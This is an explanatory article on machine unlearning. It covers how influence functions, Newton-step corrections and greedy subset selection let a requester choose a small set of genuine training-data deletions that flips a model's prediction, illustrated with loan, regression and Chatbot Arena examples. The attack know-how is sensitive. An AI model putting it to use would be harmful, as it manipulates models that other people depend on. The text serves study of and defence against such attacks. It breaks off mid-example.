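# Choosing which training examples to delete: influence scores and low-budget attacks on machine unlearning

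## What is machine unlearning, and how could a deletion request do harm?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. People in the European Union, California and elsewhere can ask a company to erase their personal data, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Most researchers work on removing the record's effect on the model quickly and completely. A smaller group studies how someone could do harm by carefully choosing which deletions to request. Some training examples affect a given prediction far more than others, so someone who could rank them by importance might change that prediction with only a few deletions. The best-known tool for ranking them is the influence function, which estimates how a model's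 output would change if one training example were given slightly less weight.

### One small classifier

A bank, for example, keeps 1,000 files on past loans. Each file records the borrower's income and existing debts, along with a label of +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. These files are the training set. A simple classifier called logistic regression multiplies income and debts each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of repayment. The two weights are the model's parameters, while a large language model has billions of parameters.

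The bank wants weights that fit the files, and a loss function measures how poorly they fit. In logistic regression, the loss on one file is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. If a borrower repaid, a predicted repayment probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training starts from arbitrary weights and takes many small steps against the gradient, scaled by a constant called the learning rate.

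Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give the gradient for a single example as

$$\nabla \ell = \big(\sigma(y\,w^\top x) - 1\big)\,y\,x$$

where $x$ stands for the two numbers in the file, $y$ for the label, $w$ for the weights, and $\sigma(y\,w^\top x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the true label. The borrower at 0.9 contributes $-0.1x$ and the borrower at 0.2 contributes $-0.8x$. If their incomes and debts are equal, the second pulls on the weights eight times as hard.

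Training ends at the weights where the pulls from all 1,000 files and a small penalty on large weights cancel out. If one file is removed, the remaining pulls no longer cancel there, but at slightly different weights. Retraining finds those weights by running the whole procedure again without the file.

Now suppose that the bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5, and a new applicant scores 0.52. If ten past borrowers who resembled her and repaid their loans ask the bank to erase their files, the retrained model may well score her at 0.48, and the bank would turn her down. The figures are invented, but a deletion attack works this way, without anyone tampering with her application or forging a record.

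### Why people want deletion, and what they get

The main legal reason is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, titled *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. An organisation must erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, though the right has exceptions. The California Consumer Privacy Act contains a comparable right. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, erasure is among the data rights that Europeans exercise most often. The report rated overall compliance as "average", based on an inquiry in which 32 authorities took part and 764 organisations answered a questionnaire. The questions concerned erasure in general rather than trained models.

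*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons for unlearning besides privacy, including copyrighted material and outdated or incorrect data in fields such as healthcare and navigation. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) adds credit card numbers memorised by a text-completion model, and the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated racist and antisemitic content it had picked up from its users.

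Companies delete personal data from models much less often than from databases. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, guidance from the French regulator CNIL, extends people's rights to the model unless the model counts as anonymous. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that a company may retrain periodically to serve many requests at once. Companies mostly do less. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams usually delete the source data, exclude the person's data from future training runs and leave existing models alone. Kota concedes that no enforcement case has tested this position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells users in *How do you use personal data in model training* that their rights over training data are "limited"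 and that acting on a request can be complex. According to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, chats that users delete stay out of future training, but users who switch training off cannot withdraw chats already used in earlier runs.

Researchers are no more optimistic about the technology. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, conclude that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements for models by technical means, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, call current methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". Services that promptly unlearn whatever data their users name therefore remain largely hypothetical. However, the practice that Kota describes amounts to retraining without the deleted data at the next scheduled run. A well-chosen set of deletions could still have its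 effect then, mixed in with the effects of every other change to the data.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The examples that deletion requests name make up the forget set. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as retraining without the forget set. Cianfarani and Cohen write this condition, for one deleted example $z$, as

$$R(D, A(D), z) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus \{z\})$$

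with $D$ for the training set, $A$ for the training procedure and $R$ for the unlearning procedure. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out, developers draw examples in random batches and in a random order, so even two honest retrainings on the same data end with different parameters.

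Exact unlearning guarantees that a person's deleted data no longer influences the model, but it doesn't protect anyone else who depends on that model. In the loan example, an exact method would produce the retrained model the attacker wants, which turns the applicant down. Bourtoule and colleagues note that full retraining can reduce accuracy if the requests remove too large a share of the data or its most typical examples.

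Approximate unlearning updates the existing model using less computation than retraining, and aims only for a similar result. Some approximate methods come with a guarantee. Under what Guo and colleagues call certified removal, the probability that the resulting model falls in any given set may differ from its value under retraining by at most a factor $e^{\epsilon}$ in either direction, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the factor is about 1.11. Many methods for deep networks offer no such bound, and having parameters close to those of a retrained model is a poor substitute. Guo and colleagues construct a regression in which each training point alone determines one weight, which would be exactly zero without that point. If an update leaves the weight tiny but not zero, the model still reveals that the point was in the training data.

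### How the main methods work

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, from Bourtoule and colleagues, is the best-known exact method short of full retraining. The developer splits the training set into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange between the models. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice. The models classify an input by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last parameters saved before that example was added.

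With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. The speed-up shrinks because requests scatter across shards, and Warnecke and colleagues calculate that 150 deletions are enough to touch all 20. Developers still build on the design. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole classes.

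Voting also limits what an attacker can do with one deletion, because each deleted example can alter only one model and therefore at most one vote. To overturn a 14–6 majority between two classes, an attacker has to flip five models, which takes deletions in at least five shards. However, Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier work by Gupta and colleagues in which SISA's unlearning guarantee fails once people choose their deletion requests in response to earlier versions of the model.

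Gradient ascent on the forget set is the crudest of the approximate methods. It runs training backwards, stepping up the slope of the loss on the forget set instead of down:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $g_F$ for the gradient of the loss on the forget set. The update contains no information about the parameters that retraining would have produced. The loss has no upper bound, so the steps can continue until the model is useless, which *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls catastrophic collapse. One remedy, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), is to alternate ascent with ordinary training on the remaining data and to take smaller steps on the forget set. Even if the run is stable, the forgetting may be superficial. The survey *LLM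 Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites evidence that ascent raises the loss on the forget set while leaving a large network's internal representations mostly intact.

The side effects of a single ascent step follow a simple rule, which *Confess What You Know* (2026) derives. For small steps, the loss on any other data changes by about

$$\eta\; g_F \cdot g_{\text{other}}$$

that is, by the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the other data suffer along with the forget set; if they point in opposite directions, the fit to the other data improves. In the bank's model, ascending on repaid files with incomes and debts like the applicant's lowers her predicted chance of repayment as well. The choice of forget set thus decides who bears the damage. The rule holds for one small step and does not describe a long run of them.

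Warnecke and colleagues replace open-ended ascent with a single calculated update, which has two versions. The first-order version can either correct examples or remove them entirely. To remove them, it multiplies their gradients by a constant $\tau$, the unlearning rate, and adds the result to the parameters. This removal step is one step of gradient ascent, and someone has to tune $\tau$ by checking how much the model has forgotten.

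Their second-order update does away with the tuning:

$$\theta' = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. When an example is removed, the parameters move until the gradients of the remaining examples balance. They move far where the loss surface is nearly flat and only slightly where it curves steeply. Multiplying the removed example's gradient by the inverse of $H$ converts it into a change in the parameters. The influence function uses the same product, so the calculation that removes an example also predicts the effect of removing it.

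Guo and colleagues use a similar update but compute the Hessian on only the remaining data. For least-squares regression, their update gives exactly the retrained model because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, it leaves a small error, which they mask with random noise added during training. The method is hard to scale because the number of entries in a Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with 3.3 million parameters would need about eleven trillion entries. Warnecke and colleagues updated a network of that size in under 30 seconds, but only by approximating the inverse Hessian, and neither version of their update has a guarantee for deep networks.

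### The attacker's position

In 2023 Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, put the attacker's problem in a general form. Let $D_t$ be the part of the training set that the attacker can reach, $\theta_u(D_f)$ the parameters after the service has unlearned a forget set $D_f$, and $L_{adv}$ a score that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The attacker looks for

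$$\arg\min_{D_f \subset D_t} L_{adv}\big(\theta_u(D_f)\big)$$

The score $L_{adv}$ encodes the attacker's goal. An attacker may target one input, such as the applicant at 0.52, and want either a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues also attack groups of similar inputs. Cianfarani and Cohen study requesters who want to raise the model's overall error rate. The narrow goal should generally be easier to achieve, because a small change to the model can change its prediction for an input near the decision boundary, while overall accuracy depends on thousands of examples.

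The attacker's access to the model matters because they have to predict $\theta_u$ without running the service's unlearning procedure. In the white-box setting of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither, so they train a surrogate model and hope that deletions that work on it also work on the real one.

In practice, $D_t$ may be the tightest limit on an attacker, because the right to erasure covers only one's own data. To delete ten chosen files, an attacker must own them, control the accounts behind them or persuade ten people to act. Users with an honest grievance can also coordinate deletions, and their requests can be the same as a saboteur's. Cianfarani and Cohen, for example, imagine a guild of romance novelists who vote to withdraw all their books from a language model. They call such requesters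 collective. They also distinguish adaptive requesters, who watch the model change before choosing the next deletion, from those who fix the whole list in advance.

The deletion budget $k$ is the maximum number of examples the attacker can have deleted. Its significance depends on the size of the training set, since ten deletions are 1 per cent of the bank's files but 0.02 per cent of a set of 50,000 images. Even a small budget allows too many possible choices to test them all. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten files from a thousand, and testing each would require retraining the model, so attackers rely on estimates.

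### Genuine, altered and planted data

The formula is for an attacker who deletes real training examples unaltered. Liu and colleagues describe two other families of attack. In the first, the attacker asks the service to forget data that it never trained on, either altered copies of real examples or invented ones, and an approximate method may apply the resulting update anyway. The service can block this by comparing a digital fingerprint of each submitted example with its training records. In the second, the attacker plants some examples before training that corrupt the model and others that cancel the corruption. The model appears normal until the attacker has the cancelling examples deleted. A fingerprint check does not stop this, because the planted examples were in the training set.

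Requests to delete genuine examples pass the same check and need no preparation before training. The attacker forges nothing and only uses a legal right, so all the harm must come from the choice of which examples to delete. The discussion below focuses mainly on this case.

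## How does an influence function estimate the effect of removing one training example?

An attacker could rank 50,000 training examples perfectly by removing each one in turn, retraining the model and recording how the target prediction changed. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function approximates all 50,000 results from a single trained model. It gives the rate at which the model would change if one example counted slightly less in training. Assuming the change continues at that rate until the example no longer counts gives an estimate of the effect of removing it.

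### Origins in statistics

The idea is older than modern machine learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the first derivative of an estimator, which is any rule that turns data into a number, such as an average or a slope. The derivative measures how much a little contamination at a given point can shift the result. A single extreme observation can shift a mean by any amount but can barely move a median. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, also credit Jaeckel, who described the same approximation in 1972 as the infinitesimal jackknife.

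In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg warned that a few cases can affect a least-squares fit so strongly that the model reflects their peculiarities more than the overall relationship. They wanted analysts to find such cases and decide whether to rely on them. The standard reference for the formula is their book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's theory, which refers to the unknown distribution behind the data, was a good foundation for diagnostics that reweight individual cases.

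These early studies used tiny datasets, in one case 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, extended the method to models with thousands of parameters and tens of thousands of training examples. They wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them, which an attacker also needs to find.

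### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the sum of the losses over all $n$ examples, including any penalty on large weights. Now give one example, $j$, an adjustable weight $w$. The trained parameters become a function $\theta(w)$, which minimises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \ell_i(\theta) + w\,\ell_j(\theta)$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary training, and $w = 0$ gives training without example $j$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $w$

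$$\sum_{i \neq j} \nabla \ell_i(\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta(w)) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this condition with respect to $w$. The weight appears directly, as the factor in front of the last term, and indirectly, because the parameters shift as it changes:

$$\Big[\sum_{i \neq j} \nabla^2 \ell_i + w\,\nabla^2 \ell_j\Big]\frac{d\theta}{dw} + \nabla \ell_j = 0$$

At $w = 1$ the bracket is the Hessian $H$ of the full training loss, so $d\theta/dw = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$. Removing the example lowers $w$ by one, which reverses the sign:

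$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

This is the second-order unlearning update of Warnecke and colleagues for a single example. To estimate the effect on some output $f$, such as the score of the loan applicant, take the product with the gradient of that output:

$$I_j = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of $f$ converts the estimated movement of the parameters into a change in the output.

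A positive $I_j$ here means that removing example $j$ raises the output. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, and they average the losses instead of summing them, so multiplying their scores by $-1/n$ gives the effect of removal. According to Koh and colleagues, adding weight is also the usual convention in statistics. Confusing the two conventions reverses the ranking, so an attacker who did this would delete the examples that support the outcome they want.

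The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that the gradients sum to zero. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that its curvature there is positive in every direction, so that the Hessian has an inverse. Finally, the loss must have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a case where it does not, using a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight lines joined at a kink. The second derivative does not reflect how close an example lies to the kink, and the scores greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they calculated the scores with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with the actual changes was 0.95.

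### What gives an example a high score

For logistic regression, the estimated effect of removing example $j$ on the loss at a target input $t$ is

$$I_j = y_t\,y_j\;\sigma(-y_t\hat\theta^\top x_t)\;\sigma(-y_j\hat\theta^\top x_j)\;x_t^\top H^{-1} x_j$$

The two $\sigma$ factors are the probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong label for the target and for the training example. An example that the model fits well therefore has little influence, and badly fitted ones can dominate. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, but it gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot, because many other examples constrain the parameters there.

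Similarity to the test example is a poor substitute for the influence score. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that, for a test image of a 7, many of the harmful training examples were also 7s. A score without the inverse Hessian would count every training 7 as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. In a large image network where they retrained only the last layer, some of the most helpful training images for recognising a fish were photographs of dogs. Deleting the past borrowers most like the loan applicant would be a reasonable guess for an attacker, but the influence score could find a better set.

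Scores can also be very uneven. In another experiment, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmissions from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, only 24 of whom were children under ten. They removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The researchers chose the 20 records by hand to create a flawed dataset, but removing only 0.1 per cent of the data changed the predictions for many children.

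The scores can be calculated without inverting the Hessian. The product $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$ is the same for every training example, so it needs computing only once for each target. An iterative method can approximate $s$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as computing a gradient and doesn't require forming the full matrix. Each training example's score then requires only that example's gradient and its inner product with $s$.

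### Influence on loss and on probability

The output $f$ can be the loss on the target input or the probability that the model gives to one of its labels. Since the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, the two scores are related by

$$I_j(p) = -p\;I_j(\text{loss})$$

If removing a training example raises the loss for the label "repaid", it lowers the predicted probability of repayment. For example, when the applicant's score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, that loss rises from 0.65 to 0.73. For the label "not repaid", the relationship is reversed, so a removal that raises the loss also raises the score. The applicant has no true label yet because she hasn't borrowed anything, so an attacker who works with losses has to choose one.

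For a single input and two labels, both measures rank the training examples in the same order, apart from the sign. They can disagree when the attacker has several targets, because a sum of losses gives more weight to inputs that the model already gets wrong. With more than two labels, an attacker also can't tell from the loss on the correct label which wrong label gains, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs to use the gap between two labels' scores as the output.

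Logistic regression converts a weighted sum, $\hat\theta^\top x$, into a probability. The same change in this sum also has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. The applicant's fall from 0.52 to 0.48 corresponds to a decrease of 0.16 in the sum, which would lower an applicant at 0.98 only to 0.977. Koh and colleagues therefore also report the effect on the sum itself. They distinguish both measures from self-loss, the increase in the loss on the removed examples themselves, which is useful for finding mislabelled data but doesn't measure the effect on a chosen target.

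### An example with three points

The straight-line assumption can fail badly even in a simple model. Suppose a model predicts $y = \theta x$, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors on the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6). The best slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, which is $23/14$, or about 1.643.

At the third point the model predicts 4.929 and the true value is 6, an error of 1.071. The gradient of the loss there is $-1.071 \times 3 = -3.214$. The Hessian is the sum of $x^2$, or 14, so the influence function estimates that removing the point changes the slope by $-3.214/14 = -0.230$. But the two remaining points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, so the true change is $-0.643$, almost three times the estimate.

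Suppose a service accepts anyone whose prediction at $x = 1$ is above 1.2. That prediction equals the slope. Removing the third point lowers it to 1.0, which changes the decision. But the influence estimate of the prediction after removal is 1.413, which is still above the threshold, so an attacker who trusted the estimate would dismiss a deletion that would change the decision.

The exact slope for any weight $w$ on the third point shows where the error comes from:

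$$\theta(w) = \frac{5 + 18w}{5 + 9w}$$

If the point loses a tenth of its weight, the slope changes by $-0.0245$, close to the straight-line estimate of $-0.0230$. But as the point loses more weight, the denominator, which is the Hessian, shrinks, so each further reduction changes the slope more. The influence function keeps the Hessian at 14, although it falls to 5 once the point is removed.

### Leverage

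The third point supplies $9/14$ of the curvature, a share statisticians call its leverage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), lecture notes on regression, defines leverage as the rate at which the model's prediction for a point changes with that point's own $y$ value. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the inputs and is high for points far from the others, especially in directions where the data vary little.

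For least squares, dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect of removing a point. For the third point, this is $-0.230/(5/14) = -0.643$. The table lists the result for each point.

| Removed point | Influence estimate | Leverage | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Slope after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.046 | 1/14 | +0.049 | 1.692 |
| (2,2) | +0.184 | 4/14 | +0.257 | 1.900 |
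| (3,6) | −0.230 | 9/14 | −0.643 | 1.000 |

In all three rows, the influence estimate has the right sign but is too small. The estimates also rank the three points correctly by size of effect, but uneven leverage can change the ranking. If one example has an estimated effect of 0.30 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has 0.25 and 0.5, their corrected effects are 0.33 and 0.50. An attacker who could delete only one example and relied on the estimates would choose the first, even though deleting the second has a larger effect. Underestimating every effect by the same factor would matter less, because the ranking would stay the same and the attacker would only overestimate the number of deletions needed.

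In least squares without a penalty, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a model like the bank's, with two weights and 1,000 files, the average is 0.002, and the correction hardly matters. The correction becomes important when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples.

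### The one-step Newton estimate

Newton's method looks for the minimum of a function by fitting a quadratic curve at the current position and jumping to the lowest point of that curve. To estimate the effect of a removal, start at the trained parameters and take one such step on the loss over the remaining examples:

$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta \approx \big(H - \nabla^2 \ell_j\big)^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

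This step differs from the influence function only in that its Hessian leaves out the removed example, as in the unlearning update of Guo and colleagues. Like that update, it is exact for least squares. In the three-point example, it gives $-3.214/5 = -0.643$.

For logistic regression, the Newton step is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Suppose ten borrowers have identical files and seven of them repaid. A model with a single weight, applied to the constant input 1, predicts repayment with probability 0.7 and has a weight of 0.847. Removing one of the seven lowers the probability to $6/9$ and changes the weight by $-0.154$. The influence function estimates this change as $-0.143$ and the Newton step estimates it as $-0.159$, so the Newton step's error is less than half as large.

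Rodríguez credits Pregibon with showing in 1981 that the linear-model deletion formula works as a one-step approximation for logistic regression. Breheny cautions in lecture notes that such approximations are usually good but may be far off if one point has a very large influence. This limitation matters for attacks on unlearning because an attacker is looking for such points.

### Rescaled influence functions

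A Newton step normally needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid this for logistic regression and similar models. Each example adds curvature in only one direction, so the Newton step for removing it equals its influence estimate times a single number, $1/(1 - h_j)$. The leverage $h_j$ now depends on the predicted probability $p_j$ as well:

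$$h_j = p_j(1 - p_j)\;x_j^\top H^{-1} x_j$$

The rescaled score and the Newton step are identical when one example is removed. When several are removed, the method adds up their separate scores, which takes little computation but ignores interactions between the examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual changes with the estimates. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes, while the rescaled scores were close to them across the datasets. They also added one wrongly labelled test image at a time to the training set and estimated the effect of removing it. The rescaled scores were again much closer to the actual effect than ordinary influence functions were.

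The results depend on the ratio of parameters to examples. The email model had 3,294 parameters and 4,137 training examples, so its average leverage was at most 0.80. A film-review model had 512 parameters and 40,000 examples, so its average leverage was at most 0.013, and the two methods nearly agreed. When the researchers trained the film-review model on smaller samples, the ordinary scores got worse. A strong penalty on large weights makes the two methods agree again, because it adds curvature that remains after any example is removed.

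Rubinstein and Hopkins also suggest why uncorrected influence scores often rank removals well even when they get the size of the effect wrong. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same factor. An exception in their data fits this explanation. In a classifier of cats and dogs, the error varied with how the removed examples were selected, and the uncorrected scores ranked the sets incorrectly. The corrected scores were also visibly off for the sound recordings. All these experiments used logistic regression on fixed input features, so they do not show that the correction works for whole deep networks.

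### When the Newton step is provably accurate

Earlier proofs that the Newton step is accurate assumed that the curvature of the loss stays above some positive minimum everywhere. Logistic regression breaks this assumption because its curvature shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. A penalty on large weights restores a minimum, but the resulting guarantee is very weak. The bound that Koh and colleagues prove allows the error to grow with the inverse cube of the sum of the penalty and the smallest curvature in the data. Penalties are small in practice, and if the data supply almost no curvature in some direction, halving the penalty makes the bound about eight times as large.

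Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, a paper accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, need conditions only near the Newton step itself. Let $C_h$ limit how much the changing curvature can throw off the gradient along the step. The slope left over at the end of the step is then at most $C_h$. Suppose also that within a radius $r$ of that endpoint the remaining loss has a curvature of at least $1/C_{op}$ in every direction. A slope of $C_h$ can then persist for a distance of at most $C_h C_{op}$ before the curvature cancels it. If this distance is smaller than $r$, the loss has a minimum within it:

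$$\|\hat\theta^{\,loc}_{-j} - \hat\theta^{\,Newton}_{-j}\| \le C_h\,C_{op}$$

If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. In least squares, the curvature is constant, so $C_h$ is zero and the step is exact.

Rubinstein and Hopkins derive the errors of both estimates for logistic regression on normally distributed inputs, with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples. When one example is removed, the Newton step's error in the parameters is of order $d/n^2$ and the influence function's is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The removal moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$, the average leverage, while the Newton step's is only about $\sqrt{d}/n$.

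These rates are proved only when $d$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$, and no dataset in the rescaling experiments meets that condition. For the film-review data, for example, $d$ is 512 and $\sqrt{n}$ is $\sqrt{40{,}000} = 200$. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no abrupt change beyond this limit. In a simulation with 512 parameters and 65,536 examples, the Newton step was still clearly more accurate when they removed larger random sets. The rates also describe the total error in the parameters, but an attacker cares only about the part that affects the target prediction.

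When the loss isn't convex, as in a deep network, the theorem shows only that some minimum lies near the point the Newton step reaches, and retraining may end at a different minimum. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method by Gunn that instead estimates the effects of deletion from extra training runs, provided that training meets a stability condition.

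### Koh and Liang's check against retraining

Koh and Liang ran the best-known early test of influence functions in machine learning on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and chose a test image that the model had misclassified. They calculated the influence of every training image on the loss for that test image, took the 500 with the largest scores in absolute value, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

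This case was favourable because the model was convex and had seven times as many examples as parameters. The average leverage was therefore at most 0.14, and a penalty on large weights reduced it further. However, choosing the highest-scoring examples made the test harder, because removing them should change the model most.

Koh and Liang also tested a model that broke the assumptions. It was a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had still not reached a minimum, and its Hessian had directions of negative curvature. They added 0.01 to the curvature in every direction to make the calculation possible. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

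Correlation measures how well the predictions follow the actual changes, but it would be just as high if every prediction were three times too small. An attacker who must cross a threshold also needs to know the size of the change. The network was also tiny compared with those in which later studies found influence estimates fragile. To save time, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps without the removed image, rather than retraining from scratch. This avoids most of the random variation between separate training runs. A service that retrains from scratch to honour a deletion request would add that variation to the effect the attacker is trying to predict.

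## How is a small set of examples to remove chosen?

An influence score describes one training example, but an attacker who can delete ten needs the ten with the largest combined effect. Choosing the ten highest-scoring examples often works well, but it doesn't always give the best set, because removing one example changes how much the others matter.

### Two versions of the problem

Let $\hat\theta_{-S}$ be the parameters after retraining without a set $S$, and let $f$ be the output that the attacker wants to raise. The most influential set for a budget of $k$ deletions is

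$$S_k = \arg\max_{|S| \le k}\; \big[f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta)\big]$$

An attacker who wants to lower the output uses $-f$ instead. The reverse problem is to find the smallest set whose removal moves a prediction across the decision threshold. Anyone who can solve the first problem can solve this one by raising $k$ until the prediction flips. The first problem suits an attacker who controls a fixed number of accounts, while solving the second shows how many accounts an attacker would need.

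There are too many possible sets to try them all. Checking every set of 10 from just 100 points would take about 200 days, even at a millionth of a second per set, according to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026). Clever algorithms may not help much in general. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so nobody expects a method that is both fast and always right.

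### Adding up the single scores

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, wanted to know whether published findings in economics depend on a handful of observations. Their shortcut assumes that the effects of separate removals add up:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \sum_{j \in S} I_j$$

where $I_j$ is the influence score of example $j$. The sum is largest when $S$ contains the $k$ largest positive scores, so the search needs one trained model, one score per example and a sort. Researchers call this a greedy method because it takes whatever looks best and never reconsiders. It is static because it computes every score once, on the full data. An attacker who can reach only some of the examples can simply leave the others out of the ranking.

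Broderick and colleagues then rerun the analysis once without the chosen set. If the conclusion changes, the reversal is real regardless of any error in the approximation. If it doesn't, removing a different set of the same size might still change it.

Their best-known example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to credit on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household's score implied that dropping it would raise the estimate by 4.95, and rerunning the analysis without that household gave an estimate of +0.4. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample, gave a statistically significant estimate of +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. The sign was easy to flip because the original estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other results they examined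 held after 5 or even 10 per cent of the data was removed.

More data doesn't reduce this sensitivity if the attacker can delete a fixed share of it. Broderick and colleagues show that as the dataset grows, the change in an estimate from dropping the worst share approaches a constant, while the standard error shrinks towards zero. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, dropping the worst 1 per cent moves an estimate by about $0.027\sqrt{n}$ standard errors, which is 2.7 for 10,000 observations and 27 for a million. But the effect of a fixed number of deletions is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. If ten deletions flip a prediction in a model trained on 1,000 files, a similar model trained on a million files might need about 10,000.

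Static selection can also work outside linear regression. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a form of logistic regression to users' votes between pairs of answers. Dropping 0.003 per cent of the votes changed the top-ranked model, which the researchers confirmed by refitting the ranking. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully built prompts, were notably harder to change.

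### An example with 24 points

The assumption that effects add up can fail in a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit the model $y = \theta x$ by least squares to two points at (1, 3), two at (4, 0.5) and twenty at (1, −0.5). The products $xy$ sum to $6 + 4 - 10 = 0$, so the fitted slope is 0. An attacker who can delete two points wants to make the slope as negative as possible.

For a model like this, Konrad and Kuschnig give the exact effect of removing any set:

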